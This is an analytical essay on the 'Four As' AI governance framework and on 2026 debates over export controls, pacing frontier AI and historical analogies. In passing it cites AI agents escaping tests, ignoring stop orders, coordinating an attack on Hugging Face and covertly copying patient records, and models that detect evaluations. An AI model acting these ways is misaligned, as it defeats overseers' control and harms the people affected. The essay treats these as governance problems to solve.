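Dividing AI governance into four problems is useful only if the problems are separate. If Authority were a form of Action, for example, a developer that solved the control problem would have solved both, and there would be little reason to give hospitals and armies their own responsibility. Prakash and van der Linde use their independence test to rule this out.

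### The independence test

The test is a thought experiment in which people have fully solved one problem, and the question is whether the others disappear. The argument has four steps:

1. If problem B were only a part of problem A, or the same problem under another name, a complete solution to A would leave nothing of B.
2. Imagine a world in which people have completely solved A.
3. Describe a case in that world in which B still arises.
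4. It follows that B is not a part of A.

One coherent case is enough, even if it is unlikely. Most disagreements will be about step 2, because they depend on what counts as a complete solution.

The argument works in only one direction at a time. Preventing all road deaths would prevent all motorway deaths, but preventing motorway deaths would leave most road deaths. Each pair of problems therefore needs two tests, or 12 in total. The Brighter Side of News reports the two researchers' answers to two of them: people who fully control a system still have to decide who else may use it, and a user with every right to the system still has to decide which judgements to leave to it. The table gives an illustrative case for each of the 12.

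| Fully solved | Action remains | Access remains | Authority remains | Allocation remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | – | An obedient model helps a malicious customer design a virus | Doctors approve whatever a controllable model recommends | Forty accountancy firms come to depend on one provider |
| Access | An approved laboratory's agent escapes from a test | – | A licensed army lets a model decide whether to escalate | Vetted companies prosper while call-centre workers lose their jobs |
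| Authority | An agent that nobody has trusted with any decision breaks into another company | A criminal personally makes every decision in an AI-assisted attack | – | Electricity bills rise near a data centre |
| Allocation | A publicly owned agent ignores an order to stop | Every citizen has a model that can design a virus | A free public hospital lets a model choose treatments | – |

Even if all 12 tests succeed, so that each of the four problems would remain after any one of the others was solved, a problem might still disappear once the other three were all solved. Similarly, a shop whose losses come entirely from theft and breakages would still have losses if the owner prevented only one of these, but not if the owner prevented both.

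Allocation passes this harder test because the accountancy firms' bookkeeping service raised no problem of Action, Access or Authority. Action also passes, because OpenAI's staff were authorised to run the July evaluation and had not left any judgement about Hugging Face to the agents, and sharing OpenAI's profits more fairly would not have stopped the attack. Authority passes because the free public hospital could have a fully controllable model and a licence to use it, and its doctors could still approve every recommendation without reading it. Access is harder to separate from the other three.

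### Two pairs that are hard to separate

A complete solution to Authority might seem to include a solution to Action, because a reviewer needs the power to overrule a model, which is a form of control. If a hospital had fully solved Authority, its doctors could notice a bad recommendation, reject it and stop using the system. Action requires almost the same abilities.

Solving Authority does not guarantee control over an AI system. An institution can solve it by delegating no decisions, and an agent in a training run can still escape. Even when an institution does delegate, controlling the decisions does not mean controlling everything the agent does. A doctor might correctly reject every bad recommendation from a diagnostic agent while the agent, unnoticed, copies patients' records to an outside server.

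Within the decision under review, though, Authority does depend on Action, because a reviewer who cannot stop the system cannot review it meaningfully. The hospital therefore cannot finish its job until the developer has done enough of its own. AIhub's article calls the failure of both together an "accountability vacuum", in which an AI system can take consequential actions on its own faster than people can work out who is responsible or put things right. An investigator would find it hard to say which of the two problems had caused the harm.

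Allocation and Access are harder to separate. Allocation includes the distribution of power, and the ability to make a dangerous virus is a kind of power. If a government had distributed power justly, nobody would have a dangerous capability they shouldn't have, so solving Allocation would also solve Access.

One reply is that Allocation concerns shares, while Access concerns totals. If every citizen had the same virus-designing model and ran the same risk of dying from someone else's virus, the shares would be equal, but everyone would still have a reason to want fewer copies of the model.

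Someone who thinks a just distribution must also keep people reasonably safe will not accept this reply. On that view, the society with a virus-designing model in every home has not solved Allocation. Access then becomes part of Allocation, and the framework has three problems instead of four. The two researchers could avoid this by limiting "power" to the ability to set the terms on which other people get what they need, which would exclude the ability to kill them.

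Access and allocation call for different policy tools. An official who wants to keep a model away from terrorists needs licences and identity checks, while one who wants to share its profits needs taxes. This difference would be a practical reason to treat the two problems separately even if they failed the independence test, and it may be a better reason than the test itself.

The test is fairly easy to pass. Road accidents at night and road accidents in the rain would pass it, since preventing either kind would not prevent all of the other. But many accidents happen on rainy nights, and neither category includes accidents on dry afternoons. The test can show that no problem on a list reduces to another, but not that the problems rarely overlap or that the list is complete. The two researchers don't claim either of these.

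One way to look for a missing category is to imagine that all four problems have been solved and ask what problems remain. Persuasion may be one. Suppose a company designs a chatbot to nudge its users towards more extreme political opinions, because angry people talk to it for longer. The company has full control of the chatbot, and the users have every right to use it and have not asked it to decide anything for them. One could call the company's influence a form of power and put the case under Allocation, but that category would be of little use if it covered everything the others leave out.

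### The hacking agent and governance mismatch

The two researchers' hacking agent shows how one product can raise separate problems. It passes its containment tests and stops when its operators tell it to, which is evidence about Action. But the Access problem remains, because a criminal could rent the agent to attack a bank and would not tell it to stop.

The agent's ability to act on critical infrastructure raises the question of Authority. Suppose a water company uses it to guard the computers that run its pumps. One night the agent detects an intruder, whom it could shut out by isolating a pumping station, but this would leave 20,000 homes without water. The company is a legitimate customer and can switch the agent off at any time, but someone must still decide beforehand whether the agent may act alone or must wake an engineer.

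The reported example ends with Authority, but the agent could easily also raise an Allocation problem. If it costs £2 million a year, large banks will buy it but small hospitals will not, and attackers may turn to the hospitals.

A governance mismatch is a measure aimed at the wrong problem. If regulators worried about criminals renting the agent and required a human to approve every attack, the criminals would approve their own attacks. Checking customers' identities would address that worry better, but it would not help the water company's engineer. According to The Brighter Side of News, the two researchers similarly say that human oversight can strengthen accountability without addressing who should hold a dangerous capability.

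A measure can be poor without being mismatched to its problem. The American export order of June 2026 was meant to address Access, and it did, but it sorted people by nationality, even though the technique that had alarmed the government would have worked just as well for an American criminal. A measure also isn't mismatched merely because it leaves other problems alone. A containment test can be good even though it tests only containment, and the White House Accord can be defended in the same way unless somebody presents it as a solution to more than Action.

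Diagnosing a mismatch also requires agreement on which problem the measure ought to solve. A security official who fears theft and a trade unionist who fears redundancies could disagree about whether the same licensing scheme is a mismatch, even if both used the term correctly.

### How a fix for one problem can worsen another

Prakash and van der Linde use the term "cross-locus displacement" for cases where a fix for one of the four problems makes another worse. Similarly, a landlord who locks the back door of a block of flats to keep burglars out may trap the tenants in a fire. The risks of burglary and fire both depend on that door, even though the two problems would easily pass the independence test.

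The independence test is about what the problems consist of, while displacement is about the effects of changing something that affects more than one of them. For example, changing the number of people who hold a dangerous model affects both the risk of misuse and the concentration of power.

Suppose that 1,000 organisations hold a model and that each has a 0.1% chance of misusing it in a given year. The chance of at least one misuse that year is about 63% (1 − 0.999^1,000). If a regulator cuts the number of holders to 10, that chance falls to about 1%, but each holder's share of the capability rises from 0.1% to 10%.

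| Holders | Yearly chance of misuse by each | Chance of at least one misuse in a year | Each holder's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 100, after strict vetting | 0.01% | 1% | 1% |

These invented figures rest on the assumptions that all the holders in a row are equally likely to misuse the model, that they have equal shares of the capability, that one holder's misuse does not make another's more likely, and that nobody leaks a copy. Another assumption, probably the least realistic, is that a holder does not become more tempted to misuse the model as its share grows.

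The calculation also ignores how bad each misuse is. On average, a group of 1,000 holders would misuse the model once a year, and a group of 10 once a century. If a misuse means releasing a virus, the damage is about the same whoever does it, and the restriction cuts the expected damage to a hundredth. But if a misuse means exploiting customers, the damage may grow in proportion to the holder's share. Each misuse by one of the 10 would then do 100 times as much damage, and the expected total would stay the same. Restricting access is therefore a much better defence against harms that any holder could cause than against harms that require a dominant position.

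The last row suggests that vetting can ease the trade-off. If it cuts each holder's chance of misuse to a tenth of what it was, 100 vetted organisations can have the model at the same overall risk as 10 unvetted ones. A regulator that is good at recognising trustworthy applicants can therefore approve more of them. But whoever does the vetting gains power over all the applicants, so some of the concentration of power may move from the holders to the vetter.

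### Restricted models in 2026

The export order to Anthropic is the clearest real case. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the government sent the company an "is-informed letter" requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model.

Access returned in stages. Anthropic restored Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a set of American organisations after the government approved this on 26 June. The public version, Fable 5, returned worldwide on 1 July, when Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on Mythos access for its other partners, including those abroad. A measure meant to keep a hacking tool from attackers therefore also determined which defenders got it first.

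Sobhan reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Some European lawmakers called the US government's ability to cut off access a "kill switch".

Britain has particular reason to worry about such a switch because it depends heavily on American technology. *Public sector worryingly dependent on US tech*, by the think tank IPPR, examines £19.2 billion of spending with the 150 largest technology suppliers to the British public sector. Firms with headquarters in Britain received 42% of it, but the share fell to 15% once the researchers excluded foreign-owned firms, those with largely foreign workforces and resellers of foreign products. The government's science advisers, the Council for Science and Technology, warned in October that the country could become a "high-value AI customer"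 with little ability to shape the technology, as Cyprus Mail's *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty* (2026) reports.

Restricting access can also weaken control. IPPR's *Locked in* states that the United States asked AI companies to hold back new models from the British AI Security Institute. If so, this attempt to limit access also kept the models from one of the few outside bodies able to check whether their developers had them under control.

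Something similar happened with information about AI research. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how quickly Anthropic's research was accelerating. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying its release could speed up other developers. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it left other experts less able to judge METR's conclusions. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, raised the redactions with Andy Burnham in a hearing on 30 November and published the transcript as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

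Conversely, fixing an Allocation problem can worsen an Access problem. In a white paper described in University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski recommend that Britain run frontier models locally, so that no foreign government can switch them off. They consider it unrealistic for the country to build its own. However, the developer of a model run this way may be unable to monitor or withdraw it, even if a dishonest employee is using it to attack a bank.

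Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that open-weight models are a sufficient fallback. The United States has reportedly considered restricting the use of Chinese open models at home. If it asked its allies to do the same, it would control both Britain's main supply and its fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski would prefer governments to guarantee one another access by agreement instead of relying on commercial contracts. They also warn Washington that restrictions can backfire. The possibility of being denied the American GPS signal was enough to make Europe, Russia and China pay for their own navigation systems.

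Displacement requires both a shift in power and a real reduction in misuse. These cases show that restricting access shifts power, but the reduction in misuse is harder to establish. If Anthropic's tests of other models are right, Britain and other allies lost access in June for very little gain in safety. A government considering another such order would need an estimate of both effects, and nobody has published one for the June order.

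### Sorting by hazard, process or enforcer

The Four As are an alternative to older ways of organising the same subject. The MIT AI Risk Repository catalogues more than a thousand risks and groups them by hazard, such as misinformation or malicious use. The American standards body NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and organised it around a process with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. According to The Brighter Side of News, the new proposal is positioned against the NIST framework.

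A manager at the water company could use all three when deciding whether to hire the hacking agent.

| Scheme | Sorts by | What the manager could learn |
|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Hazard | What might go wrong, for example that an attacker could take over the agent |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Process | What to do: assign responsibility, describe how the company will use the agent, measure the risks and act on them |
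| Four As | Enforcer | Who has to act: the developer on interruption, a regulator on who may buy the agent, the company on when it may isolate a pump, and the government on hospitals that cannot afford it |

The three schemes complement each other more than their positioning suggests. The repository would be the best for finding a risk nobody had thought of, and the NIST process would be the best for making sure someone in the company had checked. Only the Four As are designed to help the manager recognize that a question belongs to someone outside the company.

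There is some evidence that it matters who has the job of dealing with a risk. Maynard (2026), in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, compared the safety and compliance documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. When OpenAI published its first safety framework in December 2023, persuasion was one of four risks it promised to track, with its own scale from low to critical. The company dropped persuasion in April 2025, saying such risks did not fit a framework for preventing specified severe harms, and left them to its usage policies and investigations of misuse. In May 2026, OpenAI included a similar risk, "harmful manipulation", in a document it wrote to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

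Manipulation disappeared from OpenAI's list of risks while the company alone chose what to include, and it reappeared once regulators could compel the company to address it. Maynard finds little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown in between. OpenAI acknowledges that its approach to manipulation is exploratory, so the law may have done more to get the risk listed than to protect people from it.

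Sorting by enforcer may also lead people to neglect problems that no existing institution can handle. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, scored how well governance documents covered different kinds of risk. Alignment and control, which fall under Action, had the highest average score (1.04), and economic and systemic risks, which fall under Allocation, had the lowest (0.30). The analysis attributes this pattern to the tools that the documents' writers already had, such as safety evaluations and disclosure requirements.

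The framework could help correct this imbalance, because an official who has to write a name beside each of the four problems will notice if one has none. But writing "governments" beside Allocation gives no government the means to help a call-centre worker in Manila whose job an American bank has eliminated. Officials who did the exercise honestly would sometimes have to record that nobody can yet enforce a remedy.

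### Burnham's four guardrails

On 30 November 2026, Burnham told a committee of MPs that he wanted urgent international agreement on four guardrails. The table paraphrases the official wording in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

| Guardrail | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in | Action |
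| Developers are open with governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly | Mainly Action, though it would help with the other problems |
| Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks | Mainly Action |
| The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept out of the hands of bad actors | Access, and loosely Allocation |

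The emphasis on Action in Burnham's remedy fits his main worry, which was that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, so this is not a governance mismatch. The AI Security Institute had just told him that capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, though the Institute was highly uncertain about this.

The last guardrail is broader than WSOC-TV's summary, which mentions only the bad actors. The official wording includes public benefit, which brings it closer to Allocation, but it describes what AI should be for without specifying who should gain or bear the burdens. Burnham's spoken version could reduce one problem while worsening another. He told the committee that developers should think about how to "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors". That would reduce misuse, but it would also concentrate power in those actors'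 hands, even if they are good.

The guardrails leave out Authority, because none of them identifies a decision that must stay with people. An army that wanted a model to decide when to escalate a conflict could let it do so and still meet the requirement that AI "does what we want", provided the army could step in. If the G20 countries turn the guardrails into the "Manchester compact" that Burnham hopes for, this is the omission the Four As would most readily help a negotiator spot.

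The exercise also reveals a gap in the Four As. Transparency and independent checks fit awkwardly because they are ways of making an enforcer do its job, not problems like Action or Access. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's list of gaps in British law includes two more such measures, whistleblower protection and liability rules. Both would let one party put pressure on another, and neither has an obvious place in a scheme that assigns each problem to a single kind of enforcer.

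### When enforcers disagree

The framework, as reported, names four kinds of enforcer but no way to settle conflicts between them, and several such conflicts arose in 2026. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, lists a confrontation between Anthropic and the United States Department of War over the military use of Claude. Anthropic, as the developer, enforces Action, and the department, as the deployer, enforces Authority, so each could claim to be acting within its role.

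Neither side should always win such a dispute. If the developer always won, a private company could overrule an elected government about its own armed forces. If the department always won, the army would be the only check on its own use of AI, and it has the same conflict of interest as any deployer that wants results quickly.

A strict rule that allowed a deployment only if all four enforcers were satisfied would be cautious, but it would give each of them a veto, which a government could use to protect a favoured company. Within one country, legislatures and courts are better placed to decide, because they can hear both sides and bind them. In June the dispute between Anthropic and the Commerce Department ended in a bargain instead, and the terms strongly reflected the fact that only one party could shut down the other's product.

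The American government also has several roles. It regulates who may use frontier models, buys them for its armed forces and is responsible for how their benefits and burdens are distributed. A restriction it describes as a security measure may also help American companies, and outsiders cannot easily tell which purpose came first.

No court has the power to decide disputes between countries. When Washington wants to keep a model at home and London wants to test it, each government is enforcing something the framework assigns to it, and the one with jurisdiction over the developer wins. IPPR proposes an alliance of middle powers with enough collective leverage to negotiate both access to AI and oversight of it. Its researchers concede that Britain's strengths, such as chip design, offer little bargaining power, though they think other middle powers have more.

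AI governance may not need another framework. The philosopher Floridi, in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, argues that the field already has too many principles, declarations and advisory bodies, with no hierarchy among them. Each new declaration without enforcement makes the next one less credible, much as printing money makes each note worth less. It can also leave people worse off than no declaration would, because the appearance of protection reduces the pressure for real rules. Companies and governments that want little regulation can pick whichever set of norms suits them.

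Floridi complains that there is broad agreement on what AI governance should address but none on "who enforces what, or with what consequences". This partly supports the Four As, because Prakash and van der Linde propose who should enforce what. But the reported scheme sets no consequences for a developer that fails at Action or a government that ignores Allocation.

He also offers four signs that a non-binding text might lead to binding rules: a review date or expiry clause, a stated path and timetable to a binding instrument, specific duties for identifiable actors, and some monitoring or reporting. The four categories and their enforcers partly show the third sign, though "developers" and "governments" are kinds of actor rather than identifiable ones. But a journal article does not give anyone a false sense of protection in the way a declaration signed by 28 governments can. Officials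 could use it without endorsing it, for example to check whether a draft of the Manchester compact makes anyone responsible for deciding what an army may delegate.

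## Why the authors call a slowdown incomplete, and what they propose instead

Prakash and van der Linde think slowing AI development could help with part of the problem. Instead of a moratorium, they propose a minimum set of standing rules.

### The argument against relying on a slowdown

As The Brighter Side of News reports it, the argument has four steps:

1. A laboratory can pause a training run or tighten its evaluations. This may ease some concerns about Action and Access but leaves Authority and Allocation untouched.
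2. Capability no longer comes only from training new frontier models. Developers also make meaningful gains through better inference, memory, tool use and coordination between agents, and other people can copy and adapt existing models.
3. Rivalry between countries makes a coordinated slowdown hard to agree.
4. Safety requirements that raise costs may favour the firms with the most computing power and capital.

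Only the first step shows that a slowdown is incomplete. The others suggest that some AI development would escape it, that governments may never agree on it and that it would have side effects.

The first step is correct for systems already in use, such as Nolla's prescribing AI in Utah. But "untouched" is too strong for decisions institutions haven't made yet. A hospital that gets a new model once a year instead of every three months has more time to find out which of the model's mistakes its doctors miss.

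Many organisations could use the time a slowdown would give them. IT Brew's *The industry wants AI to slow down* cites a report in which six in ten American companies said they were adopting AI faster than they could govern it, and a survey in which 47% of American AI leaders admitted that their organisation had bypassed its own governance process for urgent deployments. Slower frontier development would help the first group more than the second, because a company that skips its own checks when a competitor already uses today's models would still have that reason to skip them.

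The second step matters because rules often measure the computation used to train a model. According to *The Human Utility Factor* (2026), a paper on measuring AI's effects on welfare, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer can make a trained model more capable without changing that number much. For example, the developer can let the model work longer on each question (more inference), keep notes between tasks (memory), use a web browser (tools) or share the work with hundreds of copies (coordination). The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had become more dangerous through coordination, by sharing what they learned on a message board.

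A pause also cannot recall copies of models that have already been stolen or published. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing model weights from American companies. However, nobody can steal or publish a model that does not exist yet, so the risk of copying supports limits on new models about as much as it undermines them.

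Rivalry with China is only one obstacle to the third step. Wiblin expects President Trump's veto to be the main barrier to a strong American law, although 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2% think too slowly. After the November elections, the Democrats will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats, but overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted for a slowdown, 11 other senators and up to 40 other representatives would have to join them.

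The fourth step follows because many compliance costs are fixed. If testing and security cost every frontier developer $50 million a year, that would be 0.25% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 25% for a newcomer that takes in $200 million. Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure* reports a similar concern from Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, who warned that AI companies' requests could look like "moat digging".

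The two researchers add that companies can make their systems seem more commercially valuable by describing them as exceptionally powerful. But they say that none of this makes the warnings insincere, and that a risk can be real even when a company benefits commercially from warning about it. They conclude that precautions redistribute power, so anyone who proposes one should ask who gains authority from it.

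### The reply that pacing buys time

Supporters of pacing can accept nearly all of this, because they never offered pacing as a complete policy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants companies to take long enough to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He also wants to give society more time to consider how people should use AI. Pacing is still a necessary first step toward solving the problems it leaves open.

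On this view, the order in which people tackle the problems matters more than whether one measure covers them all. Some politicians take this point much further than Amodei. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Casar could agree that a ban would do nothing for call-centre workers and still put it first, because people who had permanently lost control of AI could no longer decide anything about Authority or Allocation. The Four As framework does not rank problems by severity, so it contains no answer to this argument.

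The two researchers do have a good answer to the weaker claim that time is valuable in itself. If a two-year delay went entirely into alignment research, hospitals and finance ministries could end it as unprepared as they began. The value of a delay therefore depends on who would use the time and for what. The two most detailed proposals for pacing, both published on 30 November 2026, differ on this.

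### Amodei's five principles

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but outlines a law based on five principles. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the principles in more detail. The last column of the table sorts the principles by the definitions of the Four As.

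| Principle | What the law would do | Main problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Make companies assess a frontier model whenever they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents | Action |
| Testing and auditing | Have government agencies or licensed outsiders test for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, and let the government block releases, training and internal use | Action and Access |
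| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders roughly the access of an employee to check a company's safety practices | Action |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Stop a much more capable model from helping to improve its successors for a set period | Action |
| Pacing the frontier | Limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry | Action and Access |

The speed limit is the most specific proposal. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. He thinks today's AI cannot do this but may be able to soon. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* reports that he suggests an initial waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend considerably. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days before using any new model that advances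 the frontier to work on future models, with an exemption for safety research.

How much this would slow a company depends on how often it finishes a much stronger model. If it did so every 120 days, Anthropic's current rule would keep the newest model out of capability research 12% of the time. A 60-day wait would raise that to half, and a 90-day wait to three-quarters. Researchers could presumably keep using the previous model during the wait, so the rule would slow the feedback from one generation of AI to the next more than it would slow research as a whole.

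The waiting period addresses two of the objections to a slowdown fairly well. It has a stated purpose, which is to let people study a new model before it helps build another. It also restricts what a company does with a model after training, which a limit on training alone would not do.

The five principles do much less for Authority and Allocation. In September, Amodei listed serious economic disruption among the risks of AI, but none of the principles addresses it. He comes closest on liability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as saying that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. That could help a hospital harmed by a careless developer, but it would not help a family whose mortgage costs more because of the data-centre boom, since nobody had been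 careless.

Amodei presents his principles as the minimum a law should contain, so he doesn't claim they are complete. But his plan gives developers, evaluators and regulators work to do in the extra time it provides. It gives none to the hospitals, armies and finance ministries that would have to deal with the other two problems, so their work would need to be added separately.

Critics also doubt that the principles would bind anyone. Mowshowitz supports independent audits of risk assessments but asks who would carry them out and decide what is good enough. He expects a company could game such a report. He also thinks evaluators have not received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised them, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

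Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, fears instead that the rules would give officials too much power. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never mentions aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also thinks that laboratories with large legal teams would end up writing the rules meant for them. Amodei does want any decision to block a model to follow a defined administrative process, which would make arbitrary decisions harder. But the process would not change who holds the power, which is what the two researchers want people to ask about every precaution.

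Amodei's plan for China would deliberately redistribute power. He would combine domestic regulation with export controls on chips, blocks on Chinese use of remote data centres and better protection of model weights, because the American lead is short. Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei calls that delay "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept working at the same speed, six weeks would use up 12% to 23% of such a lead.

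### OpenAI's limits on capability

OpenAI wants something more lasting than a delay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose two principles for shared standards. Developers would observe limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and they would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold.

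The argument for the first principle is that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were too far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as people became more confident in safety measures and as human abilities grew, but would stay where they were if neither happened. OpenAI's plan might therefore have to last indefinitely, so the reply that pacing merely buys time fits Amodei's plan better.

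A limit has to be defined by some measure, and OpenAI favours perplexity combined with other evaluations. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, OpenAI calls perplexity the closest thing it has to a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one in two lowers the perplexity to 2.

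Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that laboratories cannot easily compare their perplexity figures and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The second weakness is close to the two researchers' point about inference. A company could stay under an agreed perplexity limit while giving its model more computing time for each problem, improving its memory and running 1,000 copies together. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, which come from its internal code.

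For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models improve. This focus is sensible because a developer that could no longer monitor its models would not know whether its other safeguards were working. It also puts the proposal mainly under Action.

OpenAI does not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do. Altman calls the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot". OpenAI says it wants its competitors to accept the same rules because it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it calls a real competitive cost, without knowing whether others were following comparable standards.

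A shared limit might affect competition differently from costly safety requirements. If the leading companies had to stop at the same point, others could catch up, and power at the frontier might become less concentrated. But the newcomer that cannot afford $50 million of tests gains nothing if it has to pay for them before it can reach the limit. The two researchers' warning about large firms therefore applies more to the second of OpenAI's principles than to the first.

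### Asilomar

Prakash and van der Linde look to older technologies for ways to restrain a field without stopping it. They accept that the analogies are imperfect, but in each case, as with AI, a society had to decide when a new technical ability created obligations to people who had not chosen the risk.

Their central case is the February 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, where biologists discussed recombinant DNA. Scientists make it by joining genetic material from different organisms, usually so that bacteria will copy it, and some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg had asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments, such as giving bacteria antibiotic resistance they did not naturally have.

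At Asilomar the scientists replaced this temporary halt with rules that sorted experiments by estimated risk, from minimal to high, and required stronger containment for the riskier ones. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice at the bench to sealed laboratories with airlocks. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would do little harm.

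They deferred some experiments that they judged too dangerous for any containment then available. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that might make something harmful.

The National Institutes of Health, which funded much American biology, turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines in June 1976 and made compliance a condition of its grants. Scientists then gathered evidence that many of the experiments were safer than they had feared, and from 1978 the agency relaxed the rules in stages. The Brighter Side of News reports that the two researchers value this approach because it matched containment to risk, postponed only some experiments and allowed the rules to be revised.

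Amodei's waiting period resembles the deferral of the experiments, because it would postpone one dangerous use of a model and let other work continue. Asilomar fits the Four As less well. Its organisers deliberately left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda and dealt mainly with whether scientists could keep control of what they made, the same emphasis on Action that the two researchers criticise in the White House Accord.

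The analogy with AI also fails in several practical ways. Biologists could weaken a bacterium so that it died outside the laboratory, but a copied model works as well on a stranger's computer as on its developer's. The agency could impose its rules because it paid for much of the research, but frontier developers are private companies competing for investors. An inspector could check that an airlock was closed, but tests of an AI model are less reliable because a model such as OpenAI's Astra can sometimes detect them.

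The rules may also be harder to revise for AI. When an experiment with a weakened bacterium had gone well 100 times, scientists had some reason to relax the rules for the 101st. A good record with one AI model is weaker evidence about the next, because a more capable model may be able to do things its predecessor couldn't, and the predecessor's record doesn't show whether it will do them safely.

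### Nuclear arms control

Asilomar depended on scientists who mostly trusted one another. The two researchers use nuclear arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union to show what rivals can agree on without that trust. They conclude that rivals can identify outcomes neither wants, keep channels open for talking about dangerous incidents, and accept reciprocal limits that leave the rest of their competition intact.

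All three appear in the agreements the two countries made in the 1960s and 1970s, while they went on competing in almost everything else. They set up a direct communications link in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they agreed to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. In 1972 they restricted defences against ballistic missiles and froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles.

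These limits worked without full trust because each side could check the other. Missile silos are large and don't move, so each side could count the other's by satellite, and the two countries agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites. A further treaty in 1987 banned a whole class of ground-launched missiles and added on-site inspections. By contrast, the treaty banning biological weapons had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining.

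Verifying a limit on AI would be much more like the second case. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not whether the computers inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A finished model fits on a few portable drives. Chips are easier to count, but the top of Epoch AI's estimated range for the number smuggled into China is more than five times the bottom. Uncertainty that large would make it difficult to police a treaty that capped each side's computing power. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan would see far more than satellite images show, but China would have to let them in.

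AI also involves more actors than nuclear arms control did. In 1972, two governments owned nearly all the world's nuclear weapons, so there was one relationship to manage. Ten AI developers would have 45 relationships between them, and each would have to worry that any of the other nine was cheating. They would also lose money by observing a limit because, unlike missile forces, they have paying customers. Open-weight models add an unknown number of users who aren't party to any agreement.

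The launcher freeze did not limit warheads, and both countries went on fitting several to a single missile. The number of warheads kept rising while the number of launchers stayed within the agreement. A limit on training or perplexity could fail in the same way, because developers would have a strong reason to improve whatever the limit did not cover.

The communication channels are probably the easiest part to copy. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline requires little verification, and both governments have a reason to use it if a runaway agent might look like a deliberate attack. But the governments can only report what they know. OpenAI did not connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, so a hotline would not have helped during the attack.

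Wiblin adds that stronger export controls could improve the American negotiating position if the United States ever sought a treaty. This is plausible, since a country that wants chips has something to gain from an agreement. But China might see the controls as an attempt to win the competition, as it did with the original call for pacing.

### Gene editing

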